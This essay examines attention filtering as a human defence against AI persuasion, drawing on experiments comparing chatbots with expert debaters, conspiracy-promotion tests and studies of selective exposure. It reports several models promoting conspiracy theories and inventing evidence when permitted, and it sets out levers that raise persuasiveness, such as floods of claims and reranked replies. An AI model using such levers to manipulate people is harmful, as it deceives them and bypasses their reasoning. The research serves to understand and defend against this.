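# Attention filtering as a human defense against machine persuasion at scale

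## Why persuasion depends on attention

Attention filtering covers the things people do to keep unwanted messages from reaching them, holding their attention or changing their minds. Examples include choosing one newspaper over another, installing an ad blocker, hanging up on a salesman and waiting a day before answering an offer. People have long used such filters against advertisers, campaigners and swindlers. A newer worry is the AI persuader, an AI system that tries to change what people believe or do, whether someone uses it for that purpose or it acts on its own. Chatbots have already outperformed experienced campaigners at raising money in an experiment, and they cost very little to run.

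Whether the old filters still protect people depends on how persuasion works, and much of it happens before any argument starts. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. That view has a long history in economics, psychology and political science.

### Scarce attention

In a 1971 talk on how organisations should cope with too much information, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces long passages of the talk.

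The recipient bears most of the burden of a message. Herbert Simon told friends to include their reading time when they worked out what the *New York Times* cost them. Sending more messages does not get more of them read. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, repeats an example from the same talk, about a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the minister and the staff could read the extra output.

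Recent cost data fit the argument that persuasion depends on attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one statement. The advertisements cost about $3.63 per conversation and running the model cost about five cents, so a free model would have reduced the total by little more than 1%.

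### From exposure to behaviour

The social psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a chain in which someone presents a message and the audience must then attend to it, comprehend it, yield to it, retain it and act on it. The probability of each step is conditional on the step before, since nobody yields to an argument they never noticed. Barry's *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects* places McGuire's model among dozens of step-by-step models that advertising researchers developed in the twentieth century.

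The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* lists a longer version with twelve steps, including taking an interest in the message, learning how to do what it recommends, and recalling it when a decision comes up. The Communication Initiative compares a campaign to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link. The overall result can be worse than the weakest step, because the losses multiply. A campaign that kept 80% of its remaining audience at each of the twelve steps would have about 7% of its original audience left at the end.

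Marketing scholars have disputed whether these steps happen in a fixed order. Michael Ray and colleagues argued in 1973 that buyers sometimes act first and form their attitudes afterwards, and an earlier review by Palda found little evidence that awareness has to come before a purchase. O'Brien, however, followed a panel of more than 600 housewives and found that awareness did come before attitude, intention and purchase. The dispute weakens the case for the first steps less than for the later ones. Andrew Ehrenberg thought advertising was much weaker than its champions believed, but his rival model still begins with awareness.

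Much of the research that followed McGuire used only two steps. Chaiken (1980) describes them as reception, which includes attention and comprehension, and yielding to what one has received. The political scientist John Zaller builds a theory of public opinion on the same division in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), calling the steps "receive" and "accept". He adds a third step, "sample", to explain how people answer survey questions from whatever comes to mind. Zaller starts from the premise that people differ widely in how much attention they pay to politics, and so in what reaches them.

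A course handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, sets out the model's two main axioms. The more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People also resist messages that clash with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to see the clash. Together, these axioms imply that people who follow politics closely receive many political messages but are hard to persuade. People who ignore politics are less able to resist an argument, and much of their protection comes from encountering few arguments.

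In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) reassessed his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* after twenty years. He judged its core model sound but conceded that it explains less of public opinion than the title implies. He also acknowledged Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions and then give those positions little weight when they vote, which matters for any study that measures persuasion with a questionnaire.

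### The chain as a formula

For most purposes three steps are enough. Exposure means that a message reaches a person's screen, ears or conversation. Attention means that the person actually reads, hears or answers it. Acceptance is the change in belief or behaviour among those who attended. Then:

average effect on a population = share exposed × share of the exposed who attend × effect among those who attend

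If a message becomes twice as persuasive but half as many people read it, its average effect on the public stays the same. Suppose a campaign puts a message in front of 10% of a country's adults, 5% of them read it, and those readers move 10 points on a 100-point scale of support for some policy. The average shift across all the country's adults is 0.10 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.05 points. If the campaign then finds a writer who is twice as persuasive, readers move 20 points. But if the public also grows warier and only 2.5% read the message, the average shift is 0.10 × 0.025 × 20, which is still 0.05 points.

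Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the last factor. They use forced exposure, in which researchers assign participants to a message and usually pay them to attend to it, which pushes both shares close to 1. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an effect measured this way would remain in a real campaign of YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

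In a recruitment trial, the same researchers showed 8,253 Meta users an ad that offered $1 for talking to the chatbot. This produced 73 conversations in which the person typed at least two statements, a rate of 0.9%. If a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points, as Chen and colleagues assumed, the formula gives an average shift of about 0.04 points among everyone who saw the ad.

The formula treats attention as all or nothing, whereas *Audience Involvement in Advertising* (Greenwald and Leavitt, 1984) distinguishes four levels, from "preattention", which uses almost no mental capacity, to active elaboration. The formula also assumes that people who only glance at a message do not change. In the invented campaign, 95% of the people exposed only glance. If each of them moved by a tenth of a point, the total would rise by about a fifth. If they moved by half a point, it would nearly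 double. The case for attention as a defence therefore depends partly on glancing having very little effect. That assumption is less safe for brand advertising, where familiarity alone may sell, than for a political argument.

The factors are also not independent of one another. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through Meta ads. An effect measured in one group may therefore not carry over to another.

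An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. In a country of 100 million adults, an average shift of 0.05 points can mean that 500,000 people each moved by 10 points and no one else moved. Those 500,000 are enough for a fraudster, whereas a campaign manager who needs a majority cares about the average.

### Where filters act

A filter is anything that stops some messages from being seen, attended to or accepted, and each kind lowers a particular term in the formula. Choosing sources and blocking advertisements reduce exposure. Habits such as scrolling past anything that looks like a sales pitch reduce attention. Inoculation, which McGuire pioneered, reduces acceptance by showing people a weakened form of a persuasive attack together with its refutation.

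Some filters come even later, between yielding to an argument and acting on it. Herbert Simon's father had a rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", which lets the salesman talk for as long as he likes but makes the listener wait until he has gone before signing. Simon's reason for the rule was that some people can argue faster than a listener can think, so the listener finds the flaw in the argument only the next day.

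People apply these filters alone. They also delegate filtering to an editor, a spam filter or an AI assistant, which can act at any step by deleting a message, shortening it to one line or attaching a warning to it. Herbert Simon had something like this in mind for organisations. In his 1971 talk, quoted in *Information and Attention*, he said the crucial question about an information system is "how much information it will allow to be withheld" from everyone else.

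When a persuader is very good, it matters a great deal whether a filter acts before or after a message reaches a person. A person who reads the message and then decides whether to accept it has to resist the argument, which is harder when the argument is better. A message blocked beforehand has no effect, however good its argument is. The drawback is that the person or software has to block it without weighing its contents.

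### Misses, false alarms and manipulation

A filter can err by letting a manipulative message through (a miss) or by rejecting an honest one (a false alarm). Suppose 100 messages arrive, 10 manipulative and 90 honest. A filter that blocks everything has no misses but 90 false alarms. Its owner never hears the doctor's warning, the bank's genuine fraud alert or a sound argument that they are wrong about something, so their existing mistakes go uncorrected. The filter has failed its owner, though it would score perfectly on a test that measured only resistance to persuasion.

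A more selective filter might stop 8 of the 10 manipulative messages and wrongly stop 9 of the 90 honest ones. Although it judges most messages correctly, more than half of those it stops are honest, because honest messages are so much more common. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same 1971 panel, suggested a partial remedy. According to Caulfield's summary, organisations should accept some redundancy so that no single bottleneck can eliminate important information.

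Counting a filter's errors requires distinguishing honest influence from manipulation. Felix Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can examine and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. Influence that bypasses reasoning without lying, for instance by exploiting panic or loneliness, also counts as manipulation. By this standard, a filter has not failed when someone changes their mind after hearing a good argument.

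The line is hard to apply because inspecting reasons takes attention and skill. Martin Shubik, the third speaker on the 1971 panel, pointed out that one can swindle unwary stockholders by giving them financial details and footnotes they do not understand. Every figure may be true, and an accountant with enough time could examine them and reject the offer, but most recipients cannot assess the reasons they are given. A persuader that produces accurate claims faster than anyone can check them raises the same difficulty.

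### What scale adds

A persuader working at scale can send many messages, send them cheaply, and test them against the audience's responses.

Sending a person more messages raises the chance that at least one gets past their attention filter. If a person attends to 5% of the messages they see, and attends to each independently of the others, the chance that they attend to at least one of 20 messages is 64%. The true figure is lower because someone who ignored the first nineteen will probably ignore the next. Competition lowers it further. When every campaign sends twenty times as much, people have no more time to read, so the share of messages they read must fall. Rival messages may also offset one another once people do read them. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) includes this possibility in a version of the model with two opposing flows of communication.

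When messages are cheap enough, a campaign can be worth running even if almost every attempt fails. If a message costs a hundredth of a cent and succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, each success costs $10, which is cheap for a fraudster and perhaps for a political party. Chatbots that must first recruit someone to talk to cost much more. Chen and colleagues estimate $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. Few people were willing to talk, and they estimate that showing the Meta ad to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. But this limit applies to chatbots that have to recruit an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that about 121 million people a day were already using the leading chatbots in March 2025, and nobody had to pay those people to start a conversation.

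Testing may matter most in the long run. Shubik wondered in 1971 what a demagogue would do with "virtually instantaneous feedback" from a networked audience. A demagogue could try many versions of a message on small groups and keep whichever works best. This can improve the opening line just as well as the argument, and in the formula doubling the share who read has the same effect as doubling the effect on readers. Even Chen and colleagues' two small ad campaigns hint at the gains from testing, since the cost of a conversation fell from $3.68 to $2.64 when they added the $1 payment. A persuader who runs thousands of such comparisons will also learn which messages get past a spam filter or a person's habit of ignoring messages, so a filter's record against untested messages is a poor guide to its performance against tested ones.

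## How persuasive AI is once people listen

Large experiments with forced exposure measure the last factor in the formula, the effect on people who pay attention. Their results show how persuasive AI is once every earlier filter has failed.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

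The human opponents ranged from ordinary crowd workers to world champions. The first group was 132 people from a survey platform, and the second was 87 top performers from a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the first group competed for a top prize of £1,000.

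| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. Its lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over crowd workers. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual humans exceeded the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans.

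Over two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have said at any point in them. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

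The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and message length, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits removed about 4 of the AI's 14 points in that experiment, so a filter that imposed them on every chatbot would still leave chatbots about as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

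The comparison slightly disadvantaged the humans. They could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, both of which a campaign worker could do. They were also strangers to the people they addressed, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3p. The AI clearly raised more, but the ratio of more than three to one is uncertain because the canvassers' true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The sums were also small, and participants had only just received the money.

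Most of the attitude change had worn off five to ten months after the experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Herbert Simon's father, who would not sign in front of a salesman, relied on putting time between listening and acting. A day may not be long enough after conversations like these, since an earlier experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o found that more than a third of the effect remained after a month.

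### Other comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and, by contrast, found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. The AI's advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But the search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message with no conversation. Nearly half of the participants came from Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, which had found no clear difference between a chatbot and campaign videos. Results also varied widely across studies, so the average is weak evidence about any particular model or format.

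Three of the researchers behind that 2025 study have since repeated the comparison with newer models and got a different result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots from four companies raised it by an average of 20.3. The chatbots were also more persuasive on the minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9, but a technical fault had blanked out the video there, so the 5.9 is an adjusted figure from the researchers' earlier study.

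The chatbots also had more room to make their case, writing a median of 614 words per conversation, far more than an actor can speak in a minute. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot conversation is more persuasive than a campaign advertisement, which is useful to a campaign choosing between them. It does not show that the AI argues better than the people who wrote the advertisement.

Voters' feelings about well-known candidates are harder to move. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues in which a chatbot argued for a candidate in a national election. The American experiment recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Kamala Harris supporters moved almost 4 points towards Donald Trump on a 100-point scale after talking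 with a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Few people changed how they planned to vote, and the effects were weaker but still visible a month later.

The shifts were about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Smithsonian magazine reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics. One plausible reason the shifts were smaller for Trump and Harris is that Americans had already heard most of the arguments about them, while few had thought much about psychedelics. If so, people most need a filter on subjects they know little about. All these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

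Almost all of this evidence comes from typed text, but AI persuaders can also telephone people. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary by researchers at Brigham Young University, describes an experiment in which AI callers tried to change the political views of 4,300 people. Whether the voice was male or female made no overall difference to their success. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), adds that the calls lasted two to three minutes, that GPT-4o supplied the arguments, and that opinions moved on average towards the AI's side. The topics were defence spending and aid to the poor. The experiment compared AI voices with one another, so it doesn't show whether AI callers are more persuasive than human ones. A telephone call also limits any caller to the speed of speech, which would remove much of the AI's advantage over the debaters.

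### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

A filter designer would want to know which persuaders to worry about most. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the persuader as 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

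The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how persuasive each reply would be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This made the openly available models in the test 2.3 points more persuasive on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions. The leading commercial models gained well under a point. Shubik's worry about demagogues with instant feedback therefore applies to people with modest resources, and safeguards at a few large companies would not stop them.

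Personalisation made the model only slightly more persuasive. Giving it information about the listener, such as their initial opinion and reasons or their age and politics, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. On this evidence, keeping personal data private offers little protection against persuasion in a single conversation. A persuader could still use such data to decide whom to approach and how to get their attention, which studies with forced exposure cannot test.

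In two experiments, conversation with a model was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect. Refusing to reply to a chatbot therefore helps, but reading what it sends still carries much of the risk. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for either interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The size of conversation's advantage therefore probably depends on the model and the task, while the finding on tailored messages fits the weak results for personalisation.

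Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions, and the most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the conditions they tested.

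More claims also meant more false ones. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, while making about 30% of its claims inaccurately. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims, since telling one model to fabricate evidence made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Rand argues in Science News that a persuader who needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones.

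Supplying more information does not always make AI more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to supply information and found no overall benefit. The instruction slightly helped three of the four models in their first experiment, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. An instruction is only an indirect way to raise the number of claims, so this result does not refute the link between claims and persuasion.

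### Why the number of claims matters

The 2026 contest between AI and human experts suggests the same thing. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. After Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed clearly in persuasiveness. The evidence for this mechanism is partly correlational, since slowing the AI also made it seem more human. But when the AI was slowed, participants' ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned.

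A 14-minute conversation with 37 claims has one every 23 seconds. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, checking them all takes 74 minutes, about five times as long as the conversation. A listener who wants to judge each claim before accepting it has to stop the conversation or fall behind. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may also have left people less chance to think of objections.

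How much this matters depends on why the claims persuade people, and the data fit several explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, in which case checking half of them removes about half the effect of any false ones. A long list may instead raise the odds of including one claim the listener finds convincing, and a listener who checks a few at random will probably miss that claim. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be the easiest habit to correct because the listener only has to ignore the number.

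Spot checks are more practical than full checks. If 30% of a chatbot's claims are false, someone who spends about six minutes verifying three at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one falsehood. If they find one, they can distrust everything else it says. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments evidently had no such warning. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked to persuasion.

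### Whether people can tell true from false

An AI that argues better would be less worrying if it argued better only for true conclusions. People's own judgment would then serve as a filter, and they would change their minds mostly when they should. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chatbot's argument. An automated check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

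In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, produced similar shifts of 11.9 and 12.9 points. Participants in both experiments rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the conspiracy theory.

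Simply being harder to persuade reduces the benefit of accurate chatbots as well as the damage from misleading ones. A person who halved their response to every chatbot would halve both. They would trade misses for false alarms without getting better at telling misleading chatbots from accurate ones.

Accurate conversations were, however, more likely to produce very large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Accurate conversations persuaded some people to abandon the theory, but misleading ones persuaded more people that it might have some truth to it.

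In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory fell sharply, to about 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at about 11. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot did not promote the theory and often argued against it instead. But its effect was also weaker when it did promote the theory.

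The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for any filter that checks claims one by one, because a chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Even among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, those promoting a theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. An accuracy rule probably helps most where the true facts mostly support one side, as they do for chemtrails. It may constrain a persuader much less on taxes or immigration, where each side has plenty of true facts.

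Developers differ in how far they impose such a rule. In a fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 all promoted the theories, raising belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. The researchers assigned the models at random, so the difference did not come from one group being better at judging arguments. The protection came from the model's developer, and a persuader can avoid it by choosing a different model.

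Corrections also worked well. After the misleading conversations in the first experiment, another copy of the model told participants that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately, from a model with access to the exact claims it needed to rebut. Outside an experiment, there may be nobody else who has seen the conversation. Participants may also have been partly following whichever chatbot had spoken to them last.

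People were more careful about what they shared. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. After they heard the case for it, the proportion who would share a supportive post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was clearly more than chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, falsehoods from chatbots will spread less readily than the changes in belief imply. That caution does not protect decisions people make in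 private, such as how to vote or whether to send money.

### What forced exposure leaves unmeasured

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants for their attention and excluded anyone who failed an engagement test before the conversation, so the results leave out the least attentive people. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven. This suggests that people who have started talking to a chatbot do not find it hard to continue, but it is weak evidence of how many would start. Rand calls getting people to engage in the first place a high bar, according to AIhub.

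*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a single open conversation about politics, which people had agreed to have, moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, far more than covert persuasion did during ordinary chatbot use.

Participants heard only one side, usually once. In an election or a market, rivals respond, which would tend to shrink the effects. A persuader can also return many times, which might preserve them, though Hackenburg and colleagues say repeated conversations still need testing.

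Questionnaire answers can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues, summarising that work, note that effects on attitudes and actions can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act. A persuader who wants a signature or a payment may therefore need different methods from one who wants agreement, and a filter built to catch streams of factual claims could miss those other methods.

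## Choosing what to see and read

Outside experiments, people mostly choose what they read and watch, and they tend to choose information that fits their existing views or interests. Researchers call this selective exposure. It filters messages at the first step, because someone who never opens a newspaper doesn't have to resist its arguments.

### Why people prefer agreement

The social psychologist Leon Festinger offered the classic explanation in 1957. He argued that people feel discomfort, or cognitive dissonance, when something they learn conflicts with what they believe or have done. Someone who has just bought a car would rather not read that it breaks down. Once people commit to an opinion or a decision, they therefore look for information that supports it and neglect the rest. In an early experiment that fitted the theory, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered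 more in a child's development and then chose a speech to hear. The great majority chose the speech that agreed with them.

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) recount in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* that Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed the evidence in 1965 and found that experiments contradicted Festinger's theory about as often as they supported it. Freedman and Sears accepted that most of what people hear agrees with them, but they thought the cause was often circumstance. Farmers, for example, hear other farmers' opinions because their neighbours are farmers. Freedman and Sears suggested that when people do get to choose, usefulness may guide them more than agreement.

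If Festinger was right, persuaders will struggle to get attention from people who disagree with them. But if people mainly want something useful or enjoyable, any persuader who can supply it will get their attention.

### How strong the preference is

In the standard experiment, participants first state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether to renew a store manager's contract. They then see a list of article titles or summaries, usually half for their position and half against it, and pick which ones to read. The researchers count the picks on each side.

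Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. The average preference for agreeing information was d = 0.36, where d measures the preference in standard deviations and zero means no preference. When participants had to pick one side or the other, the researchers calculated d by taking the logarithm of the odds of an agreeing choice and dividing by 1.81. Reversing that calculation gives a more intuitive figure:

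share of choices that agree = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.81 × d))

For d = 0.36, the share is 66%. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three. Selective exposure therefore filters out only some opposing material, since someone who picks ten articles this way will read three or four from the other side.

The preference varied a good deal with the circumstances. The shares below come from the same formula.

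| Circumstances | d | Share of choices that agree |
|---|---|---|
| The issue touches the person's lasting values | 0.51 | 72% |
| It does not | 0.24 | 61% |
| The person has little confidence in their view | 0.45 | 69% |
| The person is confident | 0.23 | 60% |
| The person is closed-minded | 0.69 | 78% |
| The person is open-minded | 0.11 | 55% |
| Agreeing information is more useful for the task | 0.54 | 73% |
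| Opposing information is more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33% |

The evidence partly supports both accounts. People most strongly favored articles that supported their views when their values were at stake or they felt unsure, as Festinger would expect. But when the opposing articles were more useful, for instance to prepare for a debate, people chose them about two times in three. That figure comes from only 11 groups, and the figures for open- and closed-minded people come from six groups each. Circumstances linked to defending a view explained 13% of the variation between groups, and those linked to getting things right explained a further 7%, leaving about 80% unexplained.

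The quality of the information also mattered. When the articles seemed to come from experts, d was about 0.4, and when they seemed to come from novices it was about zero. Strong opposing articles are more threatening than weak ones because they might be right. But the studies usually raised or lowered the quality of both sides together, so it is hard to separate avoiding strong opposing articles from seeking strong supporting ones. If avoidance is part of it, people are most likely to skip the articles best able to correct them.

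When people choose information, comfort can matter more than agreement or usefulness. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* describes an experiment in which people who faced a suggested threat to their health tended to choose reassuring information. They may have done so even when it contradicted their own opinion, although the researchers call their conclusions tentative. A fraudster selling a miracle cure could easily reach people who filter information this way.

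Most of this evidence is old and artificial. The median study in Hart and colleagues' collection appeared in 1981, 86% of the groups took part in a laboratory, and 84% consisted of university students. Participants also had to choose among items about the issue, while people at home can ignore the issue.

### When people can watch something else

*Changing Minds or Changing Channels* (Arceneaux and Johnson, 2012) focuses on viewers' option to watch something else. The average American household had about six television channels in the 1970s, and many people watched the news because little else was on. By the end of 2010, the average home could get more than 130 channels. In one week of January 2012, the four leading partisan talk shows reached at most about 7.5 million people a day in total, compared with the roughly 130 million Americans who vote in national elections.

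In their experiments, Arceneaux and Johnson made some participants watch partisan programmes and let others switch to entertainment. The programmes had weaker average effects when people could switch, partly because a programme cannot directly affect someone who is watching something else.

Who switches may also matter, if those people would respond differently from the ones who stay. *Persuading the Enemy* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers asked participants what they would prefer to watch, then let some of them choose and assigned the others a programme. The researchers found that partisan media can polarise both its regular audience and people who would not otherwise have watched it, so some people who normally watch something else are open to persuasion when a partisan programme reaches them.

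How much choice reduces the average effect depends on whether viewers or non-viewers are easier to persuade. Suppose two-thirds of the public prefer entertainment and would move 4 points if they watched a political programme, while the other third prefer political programmes and would move 1 point. An experiment that makes everyone watch finds an average effect of 3 points. At home only the second group watches, so the average effect across the public is a third of a point, a ninth of the experimental estimate, even though the audience is a third as large. If both groups would move 3 points, the effect would fall only to a third of the estimate. Estimating a real-world effect from a forced-exposure experiment therefore requires knowing how persuadable the people who choose to watch are, as well as how many of them there are.

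The same example shows what a persuader gains by putting its message into the entertainment. Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that qualities unrelated to politics already draw viewers to partisan channels in a similar way, and that these viewers then form a habit of watching a channel whose slant they do not fully share. A chatbot that helps with homework and recipes has many more such attractions than a news channel. People already use it for other reasons, so a preference for avoiding politics does little to stop it from raising the subject.

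### Paying people to change channels

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla also tested what happens when people stop filtering by source. During the American presidential campaign in autumn 2020, they paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival CNN instead. Lempinen (2022) describes the experiment in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

The researchers recruited 763 people who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. According to CJR (2022), a journalism review, they drew the initial pool from registered voters who watched less than half an hour of CNN a month, and 92% of the final group called themselves Republicans. The researchers offered a random 40% of the group $15 an hour to watch CNN on weekday evenings for nearly four weeks, with weekly quizzes to check that they were watching. Those viewers averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a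 week, so changing one viewer's choice of channel cost about $350.

Fox concentrated on racial protests and told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher COVID infection rates were in America than in other countries. CNN concentrated on the pandemic and the president's handling of it. After the month, the paid viewers were more likely than the others to support voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail ballots. They also rated Donald Trump and other Republicans less favourably. They remained firmly conservative, and their attitudes to policing, race and climate change barely changed.

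*Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, says that these viewers learned a substantial amount about the subjects CNN covered and moderated their views on them. Festinger's theory would have led us to expect them to reject whatever CNN told them. That they didn't suggests that much of the protection for their opinions had come from their choice of channel. Choosing a source seems to affect people partly by keeping them from hearing about some subjects.

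Some features of the experiment make the filter look weaker than it usually is. All the participants had said beforehand that they were willing to watch another network, and the quizzes gave the paid group a reason to remember what they saw. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of watching more CNN from that of watching less Fox. Moving towards CNN's account does not always mean moving towards the truth, because CNN selects its stories too.

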